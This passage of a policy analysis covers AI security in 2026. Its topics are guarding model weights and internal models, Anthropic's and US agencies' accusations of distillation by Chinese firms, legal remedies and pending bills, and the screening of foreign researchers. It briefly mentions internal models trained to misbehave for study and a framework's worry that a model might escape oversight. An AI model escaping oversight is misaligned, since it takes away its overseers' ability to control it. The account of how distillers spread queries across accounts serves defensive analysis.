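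The specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues generally agreed that strong protection for algorithmic secrets was needed and would be expensive, but they differed over whether it was worth it for a particular company. The restrictions start to hinder work at level 3, which brings formal labels for sensitive documents and a ban on personal devices. By level 5, researchers can't work on the most sensitive methods from home, may have to live on site, and can't move between the most secret projects. The last rule would seriously hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

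Developers can protect model weights with less disruption to research. RAND's specialists disagreed over whether a company should cut the number of people who can access its weights to the low tens. But most researchers need to run a model, not copy its weights. With a restricted interface, several hundred people can experiment with the model while only a few can access the weights themselves. The claim that heavy security ruins research is therefore fairly convincing if level 5 security is applied to every good research idea, but much weaker for the measures that developers still have to finish.

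### Should unreleased models come first?

A company that can't protect everything to the highest standard has to choose what to protect first. In a 2025 article for The Cipher Brief, Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney suggest starting with models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. At the time, experts put Chinese AI only seven to ten months behind American AI. A Chinese developer that stole an unreleased American model could overtake every publicly available model in a single step.

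Internal models can also be more dangerous than public ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* explains that researchers strip the safeguards from some of them for testing, and train others to misbehave so that they can study the result. Some have access to the systems that train the next model, and outsiders seldom examine any of them. The essay therefore recommends that companies protect the riskiest ones to at least level 4, which means well enough to stop a leading intelligence service's standard operations. Internal models can also be more capable than released ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built one more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

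But whether a company has released a model is a poor guide to how closely it should guard the weights. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, a thief who copied Fable's weights from a public-facing server would have had Mythos too, however well Anthropic guarded the internal copy. Companies should therefore guard every copy of the same weights equally well. Many other internal models are small and hardly worth stealing. The essay deals with this by asking companies to list all their internal models and sort them by risk.

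Isolating an internal model is easier in one way, since no outside customers need to reach it. RAND's level 5 makes an exception to full isolation for models that serve the public, because engineers had not yet developed the hardware to protect them. But isolation is harder while researchers are changing the model daily and bringing in new code. The best place to start is probably a finished model the company has decided to hold back, because employees can use it through a restricted interface and hardly anyone needs the model file itself.

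OpenAI accepts part of this argument in its rule for Critical models. But a model could be well ahead of anything on sale without being Critical. OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the worry is that a model might escape oversight.

### What a company can't do alone

A developer can see how customers use its service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes groups that misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, which the company could study because they were using its own product. It cannot see an intelligence officer in Beijing or Moscow deciding which of its engineers to approach. Former CIA officers on its staff know how such an officer would think, but they no longer see intelligence reports on what he is doing.

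Many of the national security specialists in RAND's 2024 study said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer's security team that learns only from public cases will therefore prepare for weaker attackers than the ones it may face.

The company also has few powers outside its own premises. The San Francisco engineer who copied 600 files also advised a start-up in Shenzhen. His employer could pay a private investigator to search public records about the start-up, but it couldn't get his bank statements or listen to his calls. If it traced the files to a computer in China, American hacking law would forbid it to break in and delete them. It could sue him, but American law bars most lawsuits against foreign governments, and a company can't expel diplomats or impose sanctions.

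A state that fails to steal a model loses little and can try again, perhaps with the same tools. A criminal gang might have to spend $500,000 on a way to hack a web browser, but a state that already has one can reuse it at little extra cost. A company's defences may therefore make an attack too expensive for criminals but still leave it cheap for a state.

Developers can also have trouble receiving and using secret warnings. An agency can't normally show a classified report to someone without a clearance, and the company can't keep a copy without an approved facility. Even if an executive has a clearance, she may be unable to tell her engineers why they must quickly replace a supplier. Agencies can partly solve this by removing the secret details. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that agencies can share what they have learned from running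 secure buildings even when they can't share intelligence. Nevo, who helped create the original security scale, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

Even with government help, a developer wouldn't be safe. RAND lists the NSA and the CIA among well-defended organisations that suffered serious breaches, and both agencies lost some of their own hacking tools.

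### What developers want, and what they fear

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, offers some of this to willing companies, though they have reasons to be careful about accepting.

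Developers worry that information they share with the government will leak. A description of a laboratory's defences is valuable to a thief, and government computers aren't always safe, as the Treasury found. Developers also worry about liability, because shareholders or customers may later use a company's report of a theft to argue that it was negligent. A third worry is losing control of their own products. Anthropic has already seen a government partner turn against it, in the June export order and the supply-chain dispute.

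Developers also fear that competition authorities will treat sharing information with rivals as collusion. *Frontier AI*, an undated advocacy page, states that leading laboratories can't share findings directly without exposing themselves to antitrust liability. The page argues for a clearinghouse to carry such information, and stressing the obstacle helps its case. The risk looks small for ordinary warnings about attacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and the 2015 law on such sharing added an explicit exemption. But that law lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Congress then revived it for only a few months at a time, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against sharing.

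The main channel between the companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an association that OpenAI and other leading developers started in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. That December OpenAI said it was stepping up its work with other companies on cyber threats, partly through the Forum, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The Forum doesn't appear to have published how many warnings its members exchange, or whether any concern spies and insiders as well as hackers. Through narrower channels, Microsoft and OpenAI monitor attacks together, CSET notes, and CISA's partnership with industry has run exercises for companies and officials to practise responding to an AI security incident.

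These arrangements are best suited to technical details. If a foreign group sends the same false job offer to engineers at four laboratories, the first company to notice can quickly circulate the message without naming any of its own staff. Warning rivals about a person is much harder. If the San Francisco developer dismissed its engineer and told the other members that he might be a spy, he could sue for defamation if he were innocent. If the members all refused to hire him, he might also accuse them of an illegal boycott. The company would therefore probably say nothing, and a rival might hire him. The FBI could investigate him and warn the next employer with much less legal risk, but only if the first company had reported him.

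## Who should respond when a rival copies a model through its public service?

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, requires only a customer account. A developer can warn its competitors about a suspicious account much more easily than about a suspicious employee. In 2026, companies, the White House, three security agencies and American diplomats all responded to distillation, so it is the best available test of how they divide the work.

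### How one model learns from another

Developers train a language model partly by showing it questions with good answers and slightly adjusting its weights each time to make similar answers more likely. Experts charge a lot to write good answers, but a stronger model can write them for a few cents each. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper is among more than 300 documents that Reuters reviewed for a November 2026 investigation, which NDTV republished as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

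The stronger model can also score the weaker model's repeated attempts at a problem, and training then favours the attempts that scored well.

A rival can copy a model without breaking in, by sending it questions and training a new model on the answers. The rival never gets the weights, so the new model is an imitation that tends to do best on the kinds of task the questions covered. The rival still needs its own chips and engineers. This technique, called distillation, is ordinary, and American developers use it on their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

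### What Anthropic found

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

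The evidence came mostly from Anthropic's records of its own service. Anthropic says that technical data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could compare the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

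Anthropic's account is detailed and plausible, but the company published its conclusions without the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the report to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. OpenAI told a House committee the same month that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). That gives Anthropic's account some support, though OpenAI also competes with the accused companies.

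Anthropic could close the accounts, check new customers more carefully and change its models to make their answers less useful for training. It could also sue. It had no way to search an office in Beijing or find out which answers went into which model.

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. A programmer who asks Claude 30 questions every working day would exceed that in just over a month, so an account with average use might look like any other customer's. But usage varied widely. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or more than 3,400 per account if it had fewer than a thousand.

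A copier can be harder to notice if it uses several developers' models at once. Suppose it sends four million questions to each of four developers, through 6,000 accounts at each. Each developer sees 6,000 customers asking about 670 questions apiece. If the four compare their records, they may find that the accounts are connected and that someone has collected 16 million answers. They could do much of this with technical details about the accounts, without showing each other what customers wrote.

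Developers don't need the government to run an exchange of information about distillation, but they want its assurance that one would be legal. Bloomberg reported in April that members of the Frontier Model Forum were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article predicts that narrow exchanges of security information would survive in court. Its author's organisation has asked the competition authorities to extend their 2014 assurance about sharing cyber-threat information to distillation. Senators have also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to this year's defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A short statement from the authorities would be quicker than an exemption and less likely to excuse real collusion.

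### From the April memo to the September advisory

The White House responded on April 23 with a memorandum from its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He cited information the government held but published none of it and named no companies. He promised that the administration would tell developers who was copying their models and how, help them coordinate, write best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold the copiers accountable.

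The office advises the president and can't investigate, blacklist or sanction anyone. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* described the memorandum as a statement of policy with no penalties. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar.

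NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 5, listed "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats its voluntary partnerships should address, but assigned that work to officials outside the FBI and CISA. On September 8, both agencies joined the NSA in publishing the government's most specific accusation so far, so the work was not limited to the officials assigned to it in June.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". For several companies, they listed which American models each had copied and why. For example, they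 wrote that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

The longer list is some evidence for pooling information. The agencies date Alibaba's copying of Claude to late 2025 and StepFun's to between late 2025 and early 2026, so both had begun before Anthropic published its report in February. Anthropic may not have noticed the copying by then, or may not have been sure enough to name the companies. Either way, an agency that can combine several developers' records with intelligence from abroad has a better chance of identifying the companies responsible.

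But the agencies gave no evidence that an outsider could check, and some details look wrong. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Yet they date R1's release to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of that September. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind, but that wouldn't explain how DeepSeek used Sonnet 4.5 before it existed. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt, so copying it would hardly be an attack. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully before the three agencies endorsed them, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

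The advisory has no legal force. The agencies advised developers to get better at detecting suspicious accounts, to share intelligence with each other and with cloud companies, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. The last suggestion is risky because a developer could wrongly suspect an honest customer and secretly give them worse answers, which the customer might put into a hospital's software. Closing the account does less harm because an honest customer finds out and can complain.

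### Is it theft?

Chinese officials told American officials at talks in Chengdu in July that distillation is a standard way to develop AI. People from the Commerce Department had warned that some of the copying could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting on cases of theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

They are right about the technique. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, and some Chinese researchers describe it openly. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI's models to produce training material in other languages. American developers are also in a weak position to argue that learning from others' work requires permission, because they trained their own models on books and websites mostly without asking the owners.

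The accused companies' alleged use of that technique is harder to defend. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's are similar. A developer can sue a customer that breaks these terms for breach of contract, but a lawsuit may achieve little. A Chinese company that bought its access from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. The developer could also find it hard to prove that it is owed compensation, since the accounts presumably paid for the answers. If an exchange cost three cents, all 16 million would have cost about $480,000, far less than Anthropic spends on developing a model.

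Trade secret law may fit some cases. It expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions, but it forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation. Opening thousands of accounts under false names could well count as misrepresentation. A court would then have to decide whether answers that anyone can buy contain a secret. Developers would have their best argument over the step-by-step reasoning a model goes through before it answers, because they often hide this from customers. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct this hidden reasoning.

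Copyright is a weaker basis, because American law protects only works with a human author. The main federal hacking law applies most clearly when someone enters a system without permission, and courts are reluctant to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the April memorandum describes the hacking and trade secret laws as inadequate against large-scale distillation.

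It is also doubtful whether this is counterintelligence if the companies are copying models for their own benefit. The agencies claim only that the Chinese government is probably aware of the copying, not that it is directing it. Eight Chinese government bodies published a policy package in January 2026 that encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but the government documents that Reuters reviewed don't tell companies to distil American models. The NSA can still collect intelligence on Chinese companies abroad, but the FBI would find it harder to treat a reseller in California as a foreign agent.

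"Theft" is therefore too strong a word for distillation in general, but a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names is better described as committing fraud than as following normal practice. Focusing on fraud also gives the government a clearer line to enforce, since an ordinary researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand answers hasn't lied to anyone.

### How much of the gap does it explain?

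A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one of several factors, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The September advisory supports the official's view. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. The campaigns' scale and sophistication show how much the companies value American models' answers, but not how good their own models would be without them. Just Security, which favours tough penalties, acknowledged in the spring that the public record didn't establish how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer, and the advisory hasn't changed that. Kratsios also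 conceded in April that models built this way don't match the original's full performance, according to Asia Times.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies in Anthropic's report, accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges. That might mean it gained little, or that it asked better questions. The Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 good answers were worth building a project on. They also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs, which suggests that distillation helps a company follow the leaders more than overtake them.

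Each side has an interest in its own explanation of China's progress. American officials who defend chip controls would rather believe that the progress came from copying than that the controls had failed, and Anthropic made that argument explicitly. Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering. The most convincing evidence would come from training the same model with and without American models' answers, but only the Chinese companies could run this test on their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

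If the official is right, blocking the accounts would soon widen the gap, and developers should accept a good deal of inconvenience to honest customers. If the other two are right, the same effort might do more good in protecting algorithmic secrets. The evidence so far supports modest measures, such as pooling account data, better than drastic ones.

### Who can impose a cost?

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a company that loses an account can open another. Just Security argues that only the government can impose penalties severe enough to deter the Chinese companies. Several departments could do this, but each faces a different difficulty.

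The Commerce Department can put a company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, which stops it from buying American chips and other technology without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding the companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Blacklisting DeepSeek might not stop it from querying Claude, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has previously said that using software remotely isn't an export. It would mainly limit DeepSeek's access to chips, which could still help, since Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* also recommends that the government address distillation and chip access together.

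Treasury sanctions would go further, because Americans could no longer deal with the company. That could disrupt American firms that have built products on the Chinese company's downloadable models. Sanctions would also miss the companies that benefit indirectly. When one Chinese developer publishes a model trained on Claude's answers, others can learn from that model without using Claude themselves.

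The State Department could try the trade-secret sanctions it imposed in October on Linwei Ding's company. But a jury had already convicted Ding of theft, whereas nobody has shown in court that distillation involves taking a trade secret.

Diplomats can ask other governments to act against resellers on their territory, where no American agency can act alone. They can also bargain with Beijing. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, a small sign that the pressure is having an effect. The bargaining may also explain the timing of Washington's statements. The April memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* linked the September advisory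 to coming talks on AI security.

Detection has gone fairly well under this division of labour. Companies found the accounts, and the agencies later named more of the copiers. Imposing penalties has been harder, because they compete with everything else the United States wants from China. The decision on DeepSeek stalled after the responsible officials had agreed, so giving one agency the lead on distillation wouldn't have settled it. Only the White House can decide what it is willing to give up. It would be sensible to warn a company before penalising it, give it a chance to stop, and publish enough evidence for other governments to judge the accusation.

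### What Congress might add

The main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would set up roughly this process. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on April 15, 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later without opposition. The executive branch would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models, who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts and whether governments had helped. It would publish a list of those responsible and update its assessment every year for three years. Developers could choose to share information with the government confidentially.

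The head of BIS would then work with the interagency committee that manages the Entity List, and the committee would decide by majority vote whether to add the companies. The president could freeze their assets but wouldn't have to. Just Security defends this discretion, because a president who must impose sanctions can't offer to hold them back in return for better behaviour. The discretion would also allow another delay like the one over DeepSeek, although Congress would at least know which companies had gone unpunished.

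Critics object more to the bill's definition of the offence. It relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, 何 reports. These are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a developer could in effect widen a federal sanctions law by editing those terms. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, protect open-source work and safety research, and require a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation. All of these changes would improve the bill. The summary would be especially useful because much of the government's information comes from developers that compete with the accused, and the errors in the September advisory show why outsiders should be able to check it.

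On October 22 a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed definition would help developers and their customers, including those who want to know what they may do with the answers they pay for. But the bill sets no deadline for writing the standards, and NIST would have up to a year to publish them once they were ready.

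Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act and the administration to blacklist the companies involved. The government doesn't appear to have penalised any of the six for distillation since the September advisory. Commerce blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on November 23, but over the alleged diversion of restricted chips, which Alibaba denies (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*).

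Congress has also made the most progress on chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by December 4 congressional leaders had cleared three bills for the annual defence package that would tighten controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. The Model Theft Act wasn't among them. If the chip bills pass, Chinese developers will find it harder to train on the answers they collect from American models, but no harder to collect them.

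## Who should screen foreign staff and researchers?

Developers can close a foreign rival's accounts, but many of their own researchers are foreign, and the companies would struggle to build their models without them. The figure people usually quote for the share of foreign researchers is a poor guide to who trains models at OpenAI today. CSET reported in 2023 that 70 per cent of the leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, but it counted only 217 people, whom it chose for the number and influence of their papers between 2010 and 2021. About three-quarters had held university posts while doing that work, and most were late in their careers or retired.

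In a more recent count, The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's largest research conference. It found that about 35 per cent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. It also looked up 483 people who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 per cent had at least one Chinese degree. Degrees don't show current citizenship, and some of these people are American citizens.

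China is keeping more of its graduates. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, the research centre Carnegie China studied 10,280 NeurIPS authors and found that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, compared with 27 and 46 per cent in 2022. Chinese researchers who move to the United States tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Even a few departures can matter, because one of the ten founded Moonshot AI, which now makes some of the best Chinese models.

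These figures may already be out of date. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* warns that many researchers in the Carnegie data chose the United States years ago, before the latest visa restrictions and funding cuts. The next group of foreign researchers matters just as much to American developers, since non-citizens earn nearly half of the country's AI-related doctorates, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

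### How a technology control plan works

Export law already makes some employers sort their staff by nationality. The deemed-export rule treats showing someone controlled technology as an export to their country, so an engineer from China working in California may need a licence to read a file that her American colleague can open without one. Chipmakers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have worked under this rule for decades, using technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. According to Just Security, BIS expects a plan to include management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

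The company first lists the controlled technology it holds and works out which employees would need a licence to see it. It then keeps those employees out with restricted folders or locked rooms, and applies for licences for the ones who need access. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Citizens of partner countries often qualify for exceptions that let them skip this wait, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese citizens.

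Logging who opened which file, as a chipmaker can, is not enough for AI developers, because an AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has ever stored in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging staff's prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. If a tester checks whether an unreleased model will help to design a chemical weapon, the output could fall under the stricter rules for military technology, and the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens under those rules. The developer would probably have to exclude Chinese citizens from such tests, but not from all work with the model.

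A control plan leaves large gaps as a defence against spies. Even a perfect one wouldn't have stopped the San Francisco engineer, who has a green card. A plan may also leave out model weights while BIS isn't enforcing its rule on them.

According to a report by The Information, cited by Just Security, the administration floated the much blunter option of barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but left it out of the June 2 executive order because developers objected. Ten days after that order, BIS's letter to Anthropic briefly had the effect of such a ban at that company.

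### Grading the checks by access

Just Security proposes that developers vet people according to the damage they could do, which is how the federal government grades its own jobs. The first two columns below follow that proposal, and the third divides the work in the way that seems most sensible.

| Staff | Checks | Who should do them |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people | Employer |
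| Those who query unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests | Also regular travel, foreign contacts, business ties and other signs of risk | Employer, with a questionnaire that the government helps to write |
| The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards | Also a detailed history, finances and continuous vetting | Employer, with a search of government records |

Grading checks by access matters because every check makes mistakes. A developer with 5,000 employees might have five who secretly work for a foreign service. Suppose its thorough check catches four spies in five but wrongly flags one honest person in 20. If it checks everybody, it will probably catch four spies and flag about 250 honest people, far too many to investigate properly. If only 50 employees can copy the weights, checking just them will flag two or three honest people, few enough for someone to look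 carefully at each case. The developer may miss spies elsewhere on its staff, who could still steal a training method but couldn't copy the weights.

People with experience of this work disagree about who should do it. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Agency Responses* (2025), William Evanina, a former head of the NCSC, said nobody was vetting scientists in China, Iran or Russia before they applied for American jobs. He wanted a government office that companies and universities could ask about a potential hire, and said the government had nearly created a national vetting centre in 2020. Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed that universities aren't investigators and rely on the government to refuse visas to people who pose a problem. But Charles Durant, who works on counterintelligence at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought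 universities should do the vetting, because the government has very little information about foreign students.

All of them have a point. The CIA might know who is behind the start-up in Shenzhen, but only the engineer's manager knows that he has just joined the team that stores the model weights. Government investigators can also interview a former employer in Seattle much more easily than a former neighbour in Hangzhou, and Evanina said the State Department lacked the capacity to fully investigate Chinese students' backgrounds overseas. A search of government records may find nothing on a 26-year-old who arrived three years ago only because nobody has opened a file on him.

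Employers should therefore decide who gets access, because they know what each job involves and can change it. The government should check people in the most sensitive jobs against its records, which NSPM-11's offer of help with vetting would allow. The NCSC could help write the questionnaire because, according to a nominee's answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023), it already works on the reliability of people in sensitive federal jobs and supports the government's task force on insider threats.

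### What employment law allows

Federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It also stops most of them from treating permanent residents and refugees worse than citizens in hiring, unless a law or government contract requires it. These limits still apply when employers screen staff to comply with export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking its compliance with export law. A developer that gave a long questionnaire only to its Chinese-born staff would risk a lawsuit. Giving the same questionnaire to everybody who can copy the weights would provide a good legal defence and identify more security risks.

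The government follows a similar rule when it decides who may see classified information. A nominee's answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) cite Executive Order 12968, under which agencies don't discriminate by national origin. Agencies normally require American citizenship, but a citizen born in Shanghai is eligible. They do ask about foreign relatives, property and money.

Privacy law is a bigger obstacle in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character or way of life. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies counter economic espionage, argues in *Written Testimony*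 (2026) that these requirements in effect prevent foreign-influence checks. He asks Congress to override the state law because he thinks a job candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

He overstates the problem a little. The law allows such checks and has an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct, so the San Francisco developer could have hired an investigator once it found the copied files. Routine screening is harder because a foreign service could tell its recruit to ask for the report, then use what the employer had noticed to coach the next recruit to avoid the same mistakes.

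The right to a copy also protects honest people from errors. Many Chinese people share the same name once it is written in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator could easily attribute one Wang Wei's military research to another. A reviewer who doesn't read Chinese might never notice the mistake, but the candidate would spot it quickly.

Just Security suggests working around the California law by having a government agency keep the sensitive file and send the developer only a recommendation about access. This would keep intelligence sources out of the company's personnel files. It also suggests that Congress override the state's procedures only for defined sensitive jobs and leave the other protections in place. These changes would be narrower than what Lyons wants.

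The danger is that nobody could contest the result. Suppose an agency mistakes an engineer for someone else and recommends against giving her access to the weights, without giving a reason. Her employer could ignore the advice, but few security chiefs would, since they would have to explain themselves if she turned out to be a spy. She might lose a promotion, and perhaps her career if other developers asked the same agency, without ever learning of the mistake.

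When a federal agency refuses someone a clearance, it normally has to explain why in as much detail as national security allows, and the person can reply and appeal. A system for AI companies should offer at least that, with a deadline and a reviewer who didn't make the first decision. The recommendation should cover only access to a particular thing, such as the weights, and not whether the company should employ the person. These protections would slow the process and sometimes give a spy a hint, but that seems acceptable if the system covers only a few dozen jobs at each company.

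### Universities and national laboratories

Much AI research still happens at universities, where the government can set conditions through grants. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum from January 2021, required funding agencies to make researchers disclose their outside jobs and foreign funding. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run a security programme that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. In 2022 Congress also barred researchers from federally funded projects if they belong to "malign" talent recruitment programmes, which pay researchers to pass on their work or hide their ties.

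The funding agencies are well placed to enforce these rules. They hold the disclosure forms and can compare them with published papers, which often name an author's other employers and sponsors. They can also stop a grant without proving a crime. Rebecca Keiser of the National Science Foundation, one of the main funders, told the National Academies workshop that she had meetings about cases every day, and that there had recently been more civil settlements than criminal prosecutions. But these agencies have no power over a commercial developer that takes no grants.

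Political pressure can push universities to do far more than the rules require. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. Zuber raised another problem, that universities couldn't recover the cost of "extreme vetting" through the overheads on their grants. She thought many would no longer be able to afford foreign talent.

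The Energy Department's national laboratories do both secret weapons work and open science, sometimes on the same site. Some already host frontier models. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that some AI work at the laboratories happens on less restricted networks, where an intruder looking for commercial secrets might also learn something about nuclear work.

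The House's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would withhold intelligence funding from national laboratories unless they restrict access for citizens of designated countries, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also stop intelligence agencies from funding universities with certain ties to Chinese entities. Depending on what "restrict" means, laboratories might need to make only a modest change, such as extra checks before a Chinese physicist uses an open research facility, or they might have to impose a ban. Durant, whose own laboratory could be affected, doesn't believe that banning all foreign or all Chinese researchers would solve the problem. He would rather draw a "counterintelligence fence" around the few technologies that matter most, which would apply graded access within a laboratory.

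### The China Initiative and its cases

The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018, was the government's largest recent attempt to find Chinese spies in American research. Its declared aim was to stop economic espionage, but the cases it produced in universities were mostly about paperwork. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) counts about 150 academic scientists whom the authorities openly investigated and two dozen whom they prosecuted, most prominently for failing to disclose Chinese ties in grant applications.

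Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, is the best-known example. Agents arrested him on January 14, 2021, and his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later, prosecutors dropped every charge. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* says that most of the cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries. This leaves out dismissals like Chen's, but the record was indeed poor. One of the best-known convictions was that of Charles Lieber, an American-born Harvard chemist who had lied about his paid work for a Chinese university.

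The department ended the initiative in February 2022, citing perceptions that it "unfairly painted Chinese Americans" as disloyal. The academic cases show the danger of prosecutors treating an omission on a form as a sign of espionage, but they don't show that the whole effort was misguided. The initiative also covered theft from companies, and nondisclosure can hide a real conflict of interest.

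### What it did to scientists

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying again. The sample wasn't random, and they warn that frightened people may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares are probably lower. The last figure should still worry security officials, because scientists who stop applying for federal grants also stop filling in the disclosure forms.

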